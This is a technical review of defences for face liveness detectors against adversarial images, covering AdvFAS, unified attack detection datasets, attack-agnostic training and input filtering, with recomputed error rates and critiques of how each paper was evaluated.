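The condition on f protects the live face. If f were 0.6, the live face could score as little as 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the system would reject it. The spoof needs no such condition, because its g is already below one half and multiplying by f, which is at most 1, cannot raise it.

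The published proof has an inequality reversed in the spoof's case. It would limit the spoof's score to 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.125, but the score can reach 0.18 when f is 0.9. The theorem is still correct because 0.18 is also below one half.

The assumption that g is within one half of its ideal value is a much bigger problem, because on an attacked spoof it amounts to assuming that the corrector has already flagged the detector's mistake. If an attacker raises both f and g to 0.9, the error in g is 0.9, the theorem no longer applies, and the spoof's final score is 0.81.

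Chen and colleagues point out that a suitable δ exists wherever the corrector does better than a random guess. This is true of any single image, but an attacker looks for images on which the corrector does worse than a random guess. Pang and colleagues more cautiously acknowledge that nobody can calculate the error without knowing the correct answer. They compare keeping the error small across a whole perturbation budget to training a certified classifier, which has a proof that no allowed change alters its answer.

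A general result also gives reason to doubt that a second output makes the problem much easier. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε can build a classifier robust at ε/2, although the classifier would be too slow to use.

A similar argument works for liveness. If AdvFAS accepted every unaltered live face and rejected every spoof perturbed by up to ε, a classifier could search all the images within ε/2 of a new image and answer "live" if AdvFAS accepted any of them. If the new image is a live face changed by up to ε/2, the search includes the original face, so the answer is "live". If it is a spoof changed by up to ε/2, every image in the search is within ε of the original spoof, so AdvFAS rejects them all and the answer is "spoof".

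AdvFAS would thus solve the ordinary robust classification problem at half the perturbation budget. Tramèr applied the same reasoning to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. The AdvFAS results therefore need a strong adaptive test, though they may still hold, since telling live faces from spoofs may be easier than the tasks in those papers.

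### Why the corrector can't rescue a live face

Chen and colleagues also state Lemma 2, which covers images that the detector scores below one half. According to the lemma, a live face that the detector wrongly rejects gets a final score above one half. The proof assumes that f × g reaches its target of 1.

The second output, g, cannot raise the score of a live face that the classifier wrongly rejects. If the face has f = 0.4, g would have to be 2.5 to bring the final score f × g to the target of 1, but the design limits g to 1. The final score is therefore at most 0.4, and the face stays rejected.

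The original method doesn't have this problem because it multiplies the confidence in the predicted class, not the score for "live". For the same face, the confidence in "spoof" is 0.6 and the true confidence is 0.4. The ideal A is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, which is within the allowed range. The product, 0.4, marks the answer as unreliable, although the customer still isn't logged in.

An operator could recover some of these faces by lowering the threshold. At 0.35, a live face with f = 0.4 and g = 1 would pass. More spoofs would also reach that threshold, so lowering it helps only if the corrector rejects enough of them.

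The limit does have a security benefit, because with the simple product an attacker has to raise both outputs. Suppose the system instead treated g as the probability that the detector is right and used the score fg + (1 − f)(1 − g). A live face with f = 0.4 and g = 0.05 would then score 0.59 and pass. But a spoof with f = 0.1 would score 0.9 if an attacker pushed g down to 0, without fooling the detector.

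### Results against PGD

Chen and colleagues tested six networks on WMCA. The second column gives accuracy with ordinary training, and the third gives accuracy with AdvFAS. The last two columns are this report's own calculations of what the AdvFAS accuracies could mean for customers, based on the 20.73% live share in the WMCA test set.

| Network | Unaltered images | PGD images | BPCER if every error is a live face | Minimum BPCER if the PGD result is the true robust accuracy |
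|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depthnet | 91.10% / 87.32% | 22.15% / 92.01% | 61% | 31% |
| ResNet-18 | 87.58% / 90.26% | 5.59% / 98.03% | 47% | 39% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.90% / 88.55% | 20.33% / 97.80% | 55% | 47% |
| CMFL | 86.57% / 86.10% | 2.11% / 95.90% | 67% | 51% |
| FAS-wrapper | 92.31% / 87.57% | 2.36% / 94.17% | 60% | 38% |
| PatchNet | 91.64% / 88.13% | 4.54% / 95.18% | 57% | 39% |

The gains under PGD are very large. Clean accuracy rose by 2.7 points on ResNet-18 and fell by 0.5 to 4.7 points on five other networks, far less than it fell for the PGD-trained baselines.

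Accuracy doesn't distinguish between accepting spoofs (measured by APCER) and rejecting live faces (measured by BPCER). AdvFAS on Depthnet misclassified 12.68% of unaltered images. If all of those were spoofs, the APCER would be 16%. If all were live faces, which made up 20.73% of the images, the BPCER would be 61%, and most genuine customers would be rejected. By the same reasoning, the ordinary Depthnet could have had a BPCER of up to 43%, so AdvFAS may not have caused all of those rejections.

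The PGD results narrow the range, because true robust accuracy on spoofs can't exceed accuracy on unaltered spoofs. If the ResNet-18 version really rejects 98.03% of spoofs under attack, it accepts at most 1.97% of unaltered ones. Those errors make up at most 1.6% of all the images, but the model misclassified 9.74% of them. The other 8.2% would have to be live faces, which means a BPCER of at least 39%.

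Either these models reject between a third and a half of live faces, or they accept unaltered spoofs more often than perturbed ones and their robustness is overstated. Both could be partly true. The APCER and BPCER for these tests would show how far each is true, but the paper doesn't give them.

AdvFAS on Depthnet averages 89.67% across clean and attacked accuracy, but a classifier that rejected everyone would get almost exactly the same score, so this average can't show whether AdvFAS distinguishes live faces from spoofs.

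### Results against other attacks

Against patch attacks, AdvFAS again improved accuracy a great deal, though less evenly than with PGD.

| Network | Unaltered images, ordinary / AdvFAS | Patch images, ordinary / AdvFAS |
|---|---|---|
| Depthnet | 91.10% / 92.16% | 3.90% / 74.78% |
| ResNet-18 | 87.58% / 93.31% | 10.26% / 90.04% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.90% / 89.01% | 28.91% / 87.80% |

About a quarter of the patch attacks still fooled Depthnet. Its clean accuracy was 92.16% in this test and 87.32% in the PGD test, so Chen and colleagues apparently trained a separate model for each attack. A real service has to handle every attack with the same model, and the paper doesn't report how a model trained on PGD performs against patches.

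The training attack also made a big difference to accuracy on unaltered images in the CASIA-SURF 3DMask dataset. An ordinary Depthnet was 99.59% accurate on these images. With AdvFAS, its accuracy on them was 99.75% in the PGD test, 94.39% with a PGD variant that randomly transforms the image between steps, and 85.15% with one that adds momentum to the steps. The last figure is a drop of more than 14 points, although the paper describes the changes in accuracy on unaltered images as small.

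### Attacks on both outputs

In all these tests, the attacker targeted only the detector. Chen and colleagues then used WMCA to test adaptive attacks on both outputs. They combined two ways of attacking the detector with two ways of attacking the corrector, and varied the corrector's weight in the attack.

AdvFAS reports that average accuracy stayed at 70% or more while accuracy on unaltered images remained high. The average weights unaltered and attacked images equally. With accuracy near 88% on unaltered images, an average of 70% means an accuracy of 2 × 70 − 88 = 52% on attacked images. At that average, the attack success rate is about 48%, up from between 2% and 8% under plain PGD.

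This is still much better than the six ordinary networks did on WMCA, where plain PGD fooled each of them at least about 78% of the time. But an attacker who could inject images and had three independent attempts, each with a 48% chance of success, would get into an account about 86% of the time.

The accuracy falls by 40 points or more, which is hard to describe as a small drop, as Chen and colleagues do. They credit the coupling between the outputs for limiting the fall. The coupling does stop an attacker who raises only one of the two scores, but an attacker who has the model can compute the gradient of both.

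The true worst case may also be below 52%, because an image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. If two attacks each break 48% of the images, together they could break between 48% and 96%. The paper doesn't report the combined result or the number of steps and restarts. Pang and colleagues ran each of their adaptive attacks for 500 steps with ten restarts.

Training on attacks that target f × g instead of f alone would be an obvious improvement. Pang and colleagues mention that their own training could also include the second output. The corrector would then have to detect spoofs that it would otherwise score as acceptable, and clean accuracy might fall, as it did in ordinary adversarial training.

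### Printed glasses and 3D faces

Chen and colleagues also tested Depthnet on two sets of videos of physical objects. One showed a 3D mask wearing printed glasses, with a pattern computed to fool a different spoof classifier, CMFL. The other showed volunteers wearing adversarial 3D faces for about ten seconds each, which gave 1,555 images. The team had designed these faces to fool ArcFace, a face matcher, not a spoof classifier.

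| Training | Unaltered images | Printed glasses | 3D faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.96% | 20.37% | 93.21% |
| Patch attacks | 8.70% | 89.34% | 92.55% |
| AdvFAS | 85.08% | 88.48% | 78.09% |

AdvFAS did almost as well as patch training on the glasses and lost less than a point on unaltered images. This is the best evidence that the method can work through a camera. The paper doesn't report how the ordinary network scored the same mask without the glasses, though, so the mask itself may have caused some of the ordinary network's failures.

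On the 3D faces, accuracy fell from 93.21% with the ordinary network to 78.09% with AdvFAS. The ordinary network accepted about 106 of the 1,555 images as live, and AdvFAS accepted about 341.

The corrector can't have caused this directly, because multiplying by g never raises a score. The detector must have changed during the joint training, or the new threshold must have been lower. An operator who adds AdvFAS to an existing classifier would therefore have to retest every kind of ordinary spoof. Accuracy on unaltered images barely changed, so the problem couldn't be detected from that measure.

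The images came from short videos, so many of them are near-duplicates. Without knowing the number of volunteers, it's hard to judge how much the result would vary with other people. Chen and colleagues attribute the generally lower accuracy in these tests to lighting, position and background, but the ordinary network did reasonably well on the 3D faces under the same conditions.

### Other detectors that share a backbone

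Researchers were adding detection outputs to classifiers well before AdvFAS. Kilany and Mahfouz describe a 2017 design by Metzen and colleagues, in which a small subnetwork uses a classifier's intermediate features to detect adversarial images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detection methods and showed how to bypass them. Several failed even when the attacker didn't know about the detector.

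Sharing a backbone saves computation but can make both outputs fail on the same inputs. If a perturbed spoof produces the same shared features as a live face, f and g take the same values as they would for that face, however well they were trained. Separate networks would force an attacker to manipulate two sets of features, although a white-box attacker can compute gradients through both networks.

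More recent work on object classification shows that such detectors can perform poorly under adaptive attacks, which target the detector as well as the classifier. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between the classifier's layers. With the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary images, the detector on its own had a robust accuracy of only 21% to 23% under adaptive attack.

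*VoteAlign* (2026) still uses the shared design, attaching three detection heads to a frozen CLIP network. Two heads read features from an early, a middle and the final block, and the third reads only the final block. The system averages the heads' scores and, to reduce false positives, requires a separate classifier to confirm each alarm. The heads and the classifier all depend on the same frozen network, so the test would again have to include an adaptive attack.

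As of late 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication of AdvFAS, and most later work on spoof classifiers has used other approaches. *Learning deep forest for face anti-spoofing*, from 2024, replaces the neural network entirely. Zakariyya, who in a 2026 talk still described existing liveness methods as not robust to digital adversarial attacks, tried training on hard examples.

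*FaceCat* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the next design from AdvFAS's lead author, also drops the corrector. It uses a frozen diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, in this case faces. One small network reads features from five of the diffusion model's blocks and decides whether the image is a real face or an attack, without distinguishing spoofs from adversarial images.

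On a test set of about 52,000 live, 41,000 spoof and 30,000 adversarial images, FaceCat had an APCER of 1.36% and a BPCER of 2.12%. The paper gives their average as 1.24%, but it should be 1.74%. It compares FaceCat with 12 other methods but not with AdvFAS, so it doesn't show which of the two designs is better.

The adversarial images in that test were made to fool the ArcFace matcher, not FaceCat. The only other robustness checks were blur, JPEG compression and reduced colour depth. The low error rates therefore measure how well FaceCat recognises attacks on another network, a much easier task than the adaptive tests of AdvFAS.

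## Training a detector on adversarial images as one more type of attack

FaceCat treats adversarial images as one more kind of fake face, and other teams have built similar detectors. They put adversarial images in the training set with prints, replays, masks and deepfakes, label them all as attacks, and train one network to tell them from genuine faces. Researchers call this unified attack detection. An operator could then run one network instead of several and cover a new attack by adding examples of it to the training set.

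"Unified" detection of face attacks doesn't always cover adversarial images. In *Digital and Physical Face Attacks*, Kong, Wang and Li (2022) argue for detecting both kinds of attack jointly but list only four kinds of digital attack: swapped faces, transferred expressions, edited attributes and wholly synthetic faces.

### How UniFAD groups the attacks

*Unified Detection of Digital and Physical Face Attacks* (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2021) describes UniFAD, an early detector trained on adversarial images along with other attacks. Its dataset, GrandFake, has 341,738 genuine images and 447,674 attack images of 25 types. Thirteen are physical spoofs, six are digital manipulations such as face swaps, and six are adversarial attacks, including PGD and the single gradient step.

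They first trained an ordinary four-layer CNN on all 25 types with the labels "genuine" and "attack". It caught only 63.89% of attacks. The features it learned for physical spoofs had little in common with those for adversarial images, so Deb and colleagues concluded that it was trying to learn unrelated tasks at once. They used the same CNN to divide the work:

1. Run images of each attack type through the CNN and average their features, which gives one list of numbers per type.
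2. Sort the 25 lists into four groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts similar lists together.
3. Train a new network with two shared layers followed by four branches. Each branch learns to tell genuine faces from one group of attacks.
4. Combine the four branch scores in a final layer, which makes the decision.

One group contained all 13 physical spoofs. Another combined images from PGD and the single gradient step with synthetic faces from the generator StyleGAN, perhaps because they all contain faint artificial noise.

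UniFAD caught 94.73% of attacks (an APCER of 5.27%) at a threshold that flagged 0.2% of genuine faces (the BPCER). Most of the improvement came from giving the branches sensible groups of attacks. Random groups caught 53.95%, which was worse than the single CNN. Grouping by the three obvious categories reached 92.44%, so k-means added only 2.3 points.

UniFAD caught 98.76% of physical spoofs, 97.21% of manipulated faces and 92.56% of adversarial images. Weighted by the number of test images, these average 96.4%, higher than the overall figure of 94.73%, probably because Deb and colleagues set a separate threshold for each category. A real login system has to use one threshold, because the type of attack isn't known in advance, so 94.73% is the more realistic figure.

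### The adversarial images were aimed at face recognisers

Deb and colleagues chose their six adversarial attacks because these evade face recognisers such as ArcFace, and applied them to ordinary photos of people, not to spoofs. Each resulting image shows a genuine face that a matcher misidentifies, but it was not computed to raise a liveness score. Chen and colleagues also make this distinction in the AdvFAS paper.

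The results for SSR-FCN, a specialised spoof detector, show how different detecting adversarial images is from detecting physical spoofs. Before retraining, it caught 93.19% of physical spoofs but only 0.25% of adversarial images. Its threshold also flags 0.2% of genuine faces, so it evidently couldn't tell adversarial images from genuine ones.

Catching such images is still useful because someone who can inject files might alter a selfie until the matcher accepts it as the account holder's, and UniFAD could stop that. But its 92.56% doesn't measure how hard it would be to perturb a rejected print until UniFAD accepts it.

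In GrandFake, only attack images are perturbed, so the rule "perturbed means spoof", which may have made the AdvFAS baselines fail, is correct for every adversarial image. The rule works as long as the perturbation leaves a detectable pattern. An attacker using UniFAD's gradient would search for perturbations whose pattern UniFAD doesn't detect.

An unaltered web photo of the victim may also pass, because GrandFake labels such photos as genuine. About 70% of its genuine test images come from LFW, CelebA and FFHQ, which are collections of web photos.

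### UniAttackData and its successor

GrandFake combines datasets that show different people in different settings. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection*, argue that a network could learn those differences instead of the traces of an attack. For their dataset, UniAttackData, they applied the same 14 attack types to each of 1,800 people. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning*, extended that dataset to 2,875 people and 54 attack types, calling it UniAttackData+.

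| Dataset | Total size | Adversarial samples | Adversarial share | Network the adversarial images target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrandFake | 789,412 images | 116,641 | 14.8% | Face recognisers such as ArcFace |
| UniAttackData | 28,706 videos | 10,706 | 37.3% | Not named |
| UniAttackData+ | 697,347 videos | 266,576 | 38.2% | Not named |

Fang and colleagues give a total of 29,706 videos, but later papers count 1,000 fewer physical attacks, which agrees with the original test protocol.

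The descriptions of both newer datasets list the attack methods but not the network each method attacked. In UniAttackData, the adversarial images were again made from videos of live faces. Most of the methods are general attacks on image classifiers, so the target may not even have been a face recogniser. Nothing suggests that it was one of the detectors researchers later tested on these images.

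This matters most for UniAttackData+, because its 16 adversarial methods include PGD and AutoAttack. The AutoAttack images in the dataset are fixed and were computed on another network, so a low error rate on them doesn't mean that the detector withstood AutoAttack itself.

### Very low error rates on fixed images

UniAttackData has two main protocols. In the first, the detector trains on all the attack types and is tested on different people. In the second, it trains on digital attacks and is tested on physical ones, or the reverse, and the paper averages the two results. The table gives the ACER.

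| Detector | All types in training | Physical or digital attacks missing from training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.35% | 34.60% |
| UniAttackDetection (2024) | 0.52% | 22.42% |
| MTFace (2024) | 0.20% | 1.49% |
| HiPTune (2025) | 0.33% | 10.38% |
| DINO-VPT (2026) | 0.07% | 0.63% |

UniAttackDetection, by Fang and colleagues, and HiPTune, by Liu, Yuan and colleagues, both build on CLIP. HiPTune has a tree of prompts (learned vectors added to the network's input). One level separates physical from digital attacks, and lower levels cover narrower types. For each image, the network selects the best-fitting prompt at each level.

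*DINO-VPT* (Gallin-Martel, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar tree without any text. Its detector has the lowest errors in the table, largely because of how the training images are prepared. Some live faces are turned into imitation spoofs by distorting the colours like a bad print, adding moiré patterns like a screen, or warping the face like a crude face swap. In the second protocol, these imitations stand in for the missing category, so the detector has trained on substitutes for the "unseen" attacks but not on real examples. Without the imitations, the same design had an error of 16.55%.

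DINO-VPT was trained on physical attacks and imitation face swaps but not on adversarial images, because the researchers had no reliable way to imitate them. On digital attacks, about half of which were adversarial, its ACER was 0.81%, so its APCER was at most twice that, or 1.62%. Even if every attack it missed was adversarial, it caught about 97% of the adversarial images.

HiPTune gave a similar result in a separate test. Liu, Yuan and colleagues removed the adversarial images from training and kept the prints, replays and deepfakes. HiPTune's error on adversarial images was then 1.26%, compared with 25.90% for a ResNet-50. When they removed the deepfakes instead, its error was 7.63%.

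So a good detector can recognise these adversarial images without any adversarial training examples, which suggests that the images don't seriously challenge it. This is possibly because Fang and colleagues made both the deepfakes and the adversarial images by altering only the face and then merging it back into the original background. A detector may have learned the traces of that merging, which an attacker who perturbs a whole image wouldn't leave.

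### Attacking the finished detector

None of the papers on UniFAD, UniAttackDetection, HiPTune and DINO-VPT reports an attack on the finished detector, so none gives a robust accuracy.

A direct test would run PGD on the detector's final score, starting from prints and replays that the detector rejects. UniFAD should be as straightforward to attack this way as HRFP was, since gradients pass through all four branches.

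Testing the prompt trees takes more care. DINO-VPT picks one prompt at each level, and a small change to the image may not affect that choice until it suddenly switches. An ordinary gradient doesn't capture the switch, so a PGD attack might fail even if the detector isn't robust. But the tree has only five routes: live, face forgery, adversarial, print and replay. A tester could attack each route separately, adding a loss term that steers the image into that route, and count the attack on an image as successful if any route works.

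### The effect on ordinary spoofs

Training a detector on more types of attack could make it worse at detecting prints and replays, which will be the most common attacks in use. When Deb and colleagues retrained SSR-FCN on all 25 types, its detection rate for physical spoofs fell from 93.19% to 89.19%. UniFAD's rate was 98.76%, but they didn't train a version of it on physical spoofs alone, so it is unknown whether the additional attack types helped or hurt it.

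Liu, Yuan and colleagues made a more direct comparison using other datasets. They trained each model on physical spoofs alone, then on physical spoofs and deepfakes together, and tested both versions on three spoof datasets not used in training. Each cell gives the error rate after training on spoofs alone, then after joint training, at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equal.

| Model | MSU-MFSD | 3DMask | ROSE-Youtu |
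|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPixBiS | 15.71% / 13.33% | 46.42% / 40.19% | 28.23% / 32.80% |
| CDCN++ | 22.80% / 31.90% | 52.76% / 43.83% | 32.01% / 33.19% |
| CLIP | 12.86% / 10.24% | 26.74% / 23.58% | 14.61% / 26.86% |
| HiPTune | 6.56% / 3.84% | 11.57% / 11.72% | 12.82% / 8.99% |

Across the eight models trained both ways, the error rose in 12 of the 24 comparisons and fell in the other 12. On ROSE-Youtu it rose for six of the eight. Joint training evidently does not consistently raise the error, but it can raise it sharply for a particular model on a particular dataset, as it did for CLIP on ROSE-Youtu. An operator would have to retest on ordinary spoofs after adding each new attack category.

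The added attacks in this comparison were all deepfakes. Adding adversarial images could do a different amount of harm, especially if they target the detector itself. Most of the adversarially trained baselines in the AdvFAS paper, which were trained on such images, became nearly useless on unaltered faces.

### Types missing from training

UniFAD's detection rate fell from 94.73% to an average of 80.68% when Deb and colleagues held out eight of the 25 attack types from training. The held-out types came from all four groups, so the network had always trained on something similar to each.

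UniAttackData+ is harder. HiPTune's average classification error rate (ACER) on it was 7.31% on new people, 14.26% on new attack methods within familiar categories, and 25.68% when it was trained on simpler attacks and tested on 3D masks and faces from image generators. That last test contained no adversarial images. Several other detectors had errors above 40%, not much better than guessing.

Other results on this dataset are difficult to rank against these, because a lower error on a different subset may only mean that the subset was easier. *Paired-Sampling Contrastive Framework for Joint Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2025) reports an ACER of 2.10% for a small CNN trained on matched pairs of live and spoof images. That result comes from a challenge at the computer vision conference ICCV 2025, which apparently used data from UniAttackData+. *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for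 Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (2025) used a subset with 21,528 training samples and 5,383 test samples.

Changing the whole dataset has a larger effect. After training on UniAttackData and a third collection, HiPTune had an error of 25.93% on UniAttackData+. Its error was 32.93% when the third collection was used for testing instead. DINO-VPT had an error of only 0.07% on UniAttackData, but its HTER averaged 9.71% when Gallin-Martel and colleagues trained it on three older datasets of prints and replays and tested it on a fourth. Detectors have the same weakness with deepfakes. *Unified Face Matching and Physical-Digital Spoofing Attack Detection* (2025) reports 72.36% accuracy on unfamiliar deepfakes with edited attributes.

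### Attack-agnostic training and the other meaning of "adversarial"

A team can generate new attack types during training instead of collecting more of them. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2023) do this in *Attack-Agnostic Deep Face Anti-Spoofing* and call their method adversarial training. Readers may confuse it with the min-max training that Mądry and colleagues proposed.

The system alternates between training its attacking half and its defending half. In the attacking half, a generator turns a live face into an imitation print or replay, while a second network learns to tell the imitations from real spoofs. The "adversarial" in "generative adversarial network" refers to this competition. A small additional network, the drifter, then alters the imitation further to increase the detector's error. In the defending half, the detector learns to reject these altered images.

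The drifter tries to minimise

(squared size of the change) − 0.1 × (the detector's error).

In a hypothetical example, a change has a squared size of 0.03. If it raises the detector's error by 0.5, the total falls by 0.02 and the drifter learns to make that change. If it raises the error by only 0.2, the total rises by 0.01 and the drifter learns to avoid it.

Large changes are therefore penalised but not forbidden, and there is no budget ε within which the detector must be correct. The drifter is a two-layer network that produces one change per image in a single pass, so it can easily miss a perturbation that PGD would find. The generator keeps the images close to real prints and replays, which helps prepare the detector for an unfamiliar printer but leaves most small perturbations unexplored.

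The method works well on ordinary spoofs. Liu, Tan and colleagues added it to two existing classifiers and tested them on OULU-NPU. "Auxiliary" is the depth-map design from the first section.

| OULU-NPU test | Auxiliary, ACER before / after | CDCN, ACER before / after |
|---|---|---|
| New lighting and background | 1.6% / 1.6% | 1.0% / 0.4% |
| New printers and screens | 2.7% / 1.1% | 1.5% / 1.2% |
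| New phones | 2.9% / 2.2% | 2.3% / 1.7% |
| All of these together | 9.5% / 3.0% | 6.9% / 5.3% |

In the hardest test, CDCN improved only because it rejected fewer live faces. Its BPCER fell from 9.2% to 5.7%, while its APCER rose slightly, from 4.6% to 4.9%. Auxiliary improved on both measures.

Liu, Tan and colleagues did not test either classifier against small computed perturbations. This would be easy to test for CDCN, because the Amazon team has already run PGD on a version trained on OULU-NPU. Running the same attack on CDCN trained with and without the generated spoofs, at the same BPCER, would show whether training on those spoofs gives any protection against small perturbations.

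## Cleaning or randomising the image before classification

Every defence so far changes the classifier or its training. An operator can instead keep the classifier and process each image before the classifier scores it. If T stands for the processing, the score becomes f(T(x)) instead of f(x). The same T could work with many classifiers, and some versions need no training at all. There are five common kinds:

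- Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it. A median filter uses the middle value instead, which removes isolated bright or dark pixels.
- JPEG compression describes each 8 × 8 block of the image as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each one. It usually rounds fine patterns most coarsely, so many faint ones disappear.
- Random resizing and cropping shifts the image slightly differently each time, so the perturbation no longer lines up with the pixels it was computed for.
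- A learned denoiser is a network trained on pairs of images, one perturbed and one not, to turn the first into the second.
- Diffusion purification adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a generative model.

All five methods can weaken an adversarial perturbation that was computed without accounting for them. For liveness detection, they must also preserve the traces of printing and replay, which can be as faint as the perturbation.

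### Nine altered pixels

AdvFAS (Chen and colleagues) cites *Unraveling robustness of deep face anti-spoofing models against pixel attacks* (Bousnina, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) as a defence that uses eight data augmentations against one specific attack. Bousnina's doctoral thesis, *Biometric authentication systems' security* (2021), which has a chapter with the same title, concludes that augmentation did not effectively protect the models.

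Bousnina applied the augmentations to the training images, so they did not clean images before classification either. The aim was to find out whether training on randomly altered faces would make a classifier harder to fool. Six of the eight settings made a single change: shifting, shearing, zooming, rotating, flipping or altering the colour channels. The seventh combined all six, and the eighth used no augmentation.

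The classifier was a retrained VGG-16 that took 32 × 32 pixel face images. The attack came from *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which fooled three object classifiers 64% to 72% of the time by changing a single pixel. The attack uses differential evolution, a search that maintains a population of candidate changes, combines them into new ones and keeps the better ones. The search needs only the model's scores, so this is a query attack. The attack limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes, so the usual budget ε doesn't apply.

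Bousnina let the attack change nine of the 1,024 pixels. Each cell gives the share of spoofs accepted as live (APCER) before and after the attack.

| Dataset | No augmentation | Shifting only | All augmentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DMAD (masks) | 0% / 19% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 52% |
| CASIA | 18.7% / 70.4% | 4.8% / 54.6% | 5.2% / 72.6% |
| Replay-Attack | 1.8% / 26.5% | 0.1% / 15.6% | 0% / 33.6% |
| ROSE-Youtu | 9.1% / 60.4% | 12.2% / 52.6% | 9.9% / 63.7% |

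Using all the augmentations improved clean accuracy on the harder datasets, from 83.5% to 96.0% on CASIA and from 87.9% to 91.9% on ROSE-Youtu. The BPCER, which can be calculated because the test sets contained equal numbers of live and fake images, fell from 14.3% to 2.8% on CASIA. But the attack succeeded more often on all four datasets.

Shifting alone reduced the attack's success on all four, but the size of the effect is uncertain because results also varied a lot with the length of training. With all augmentations on Replay-Attack, the classifier accepted 58.3% of the altered spoofs after 40,000 training steps and 33.6% after 50,000, although it rejected every unaltered spoof at both points. That 24.7-point difference is more than twice the 11-point reduction from shifting. Other single augmentations could be harmful. With rotation alone, the classifier accepted all 100 altered mask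 images in the 3DMAD test.

The attack could also have achieved higher success rates than these. Bousnina ran it for 200 rounds in the main tests but found that the success rate generally kept rising until about 300.

A median filter might have stopped this attack. In a 3 × 3 window, up to four of the nine values can be extreme without making the median extreme, so scattered altered pixels would disappear. The filter would do less against PGD, which makes a small change to almost every pixel. It would also remove fine detail from a face only 32 pixels wide. Bousnina did not test any filters.

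Augmentation is still worth using to prepare a classifier for unfamiliar spoofs. *Leveraging Intermediate Features of Vision Transformer for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) combines two methods for this. One adds print noise, colour changes and interference fringes to the training images. The other pastes patches of live faces into spoof images and keeps the label "spoof".

### One blur acting on two faint patterns

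Suppose a camera photographs a screen, and moiré stripes change the brightness along a row of pixels in a repeating pattern of +4, 0, −4, 0 levels. A simple classifier measures the amplitude of the stripes and rejects the image if the amplitude is 3 or more. An attacker adds the repeating pattern −2, 0, +2, 0, which lowers the amplitude to 2, and the spoof passes.

The operator now adds a blur that replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. The peak of +4 has a zero on either side, so it becomes +2. The perturbation also shrinks by half because it repeats at the same spacing.

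| | Height before blur | Height after blur |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes in a live face | 0 | 0 |
| Stripes in an ordinary spoof | 4 | 2 |
| The perturbation alone | 2 | 1 |
| Stripes in the perturbed spoof | 2 | 1 |

With the threshold still at 3, the classifier now accepts the ordinary spoof as well, so the blur has made the system worse. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 makes the classifier reject the ordinary spoof and accept the perturbed one, as it did before the blur. Retraining the classifier on blurred images would have much the same effect.

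A blur helps only when the perturbation is finer than the cues. The same filter removes a perturbation that alternates +2, −2 from one pixel to the next, but stripes that repeat every eight pixels keep about 85% of their amplitude. An attacker who knows about the blur can use coarser patterns. *FaceShield* (2024), a method for protecting photos against deepfake generators, puts its perturbations in the low frequencies. They lost little effectiveness after JPEG compression, resizing and a reduction in colour depth.

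Blurring may also make a live face look like a spoof, because lost skin detail is one of the signs of a print. A filter could therefore raise both APCER and BPCER.

No published study appears to report APCER and BPCER for a face spoof classifier before and after filtering or purification. In the closest liveness result, Khan found that errors rise as the image shrinks, even when the model is retrained at each size. Shrinking discards fine detail much as blurring does.

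Two related tasks show a similar pattern. *R-FLoRA* (2026) tests a detector of morphed faces, which blend photos of two people, without retraining it on degraded images. Its error rose steadily as blur increased. JPEG compression at quality 90 or 70 made little difference, but the error was 8.07% at quality 50 and 12.77% at quality 30. The detector in *Detecting Photoshopped Faces by Scripting Photoshop* (2019) did no better than chance under heavy blur. It performed fairly well under JPEG compression, but its training had included compressed images and not blurred ones.

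Mild JPEG compression may therefore be the filter that damages the spoof cues least, but it isn't necessarily a useful defence, because a setting gentle enough to preserve moiré may also preserve the adversarial perturbation.

An operator could avoid one of these problems by scoring both the original and the filtered image and accepting the face only if both pass. An ordinary spoof would still have to get past the original classifier, so the filter could not raise APCER. However, BPCER could only stay the same or rise, and an adaptive attacker would look for a single perturbation that gets a spoof past both checks. In the stripe example, if the threshold stays at 3, the perturbed spoof passes both even without such a search.

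Another option is a transformation that keeps texture. *Learning deep forest for face anti-spoofing* converts the image to local binary patterns before its decision trees classify it. Adversarial images raised its equal error rate by less than 3 points, compared with at least 8 for a CNN or a vision transformer. Its error on ordinary images from the MSU USSA dataset was 1.56%, so the conversion evidently preserves useful spoof cues. Like Cai and Chen's earlier version, the method could still be open to query attacks.

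### Smoothing in voice and fingerprint systems

The nearest direct test of filtering comes from voice authentication. *Defense against adversarial attacks on spoofing countermeasures of ASV*, discussed earlier for its adversarial training results, also smooths the input to its two networks, SENet and a modified VGG. The networks detect synthetic or converted speech from a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy a recording has at each frequency over time. The filters average neighbouring points of that picture, as they would pixels in a photo.

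| Input | SENet | VGG | SENet, adversarially trained | VGG, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.97% | 99.99% | 99.75% | 99.99% |
| Attacked | 48.32% | 37.06% | 92.40% | 98.60% |
| Attacked, then median filter | 82.00% | 92.72% | 93.74% | 98.96% |
| Attacked, then mean filter | 82.39% | 93.95% | 93.76% | 99.24% |
| Attacked, then Gaussian filter | 78.93% | 84.39% | 83.72% | 87.22% |

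For the ordinary networks, all three filters restored much of the accuracy lost to the attack. For the adversarially trained networks, the median and mean filters added at most 1.4 points, and the Gaussian filter reduced accuracy by 8.7 points on SENet and 11.4 on VGG. The attack had little effect on the adversarially trained VGG, so the Gaussian filter itself must have caused most of that network's new errors, probably by removing or distorting something the network relied on.

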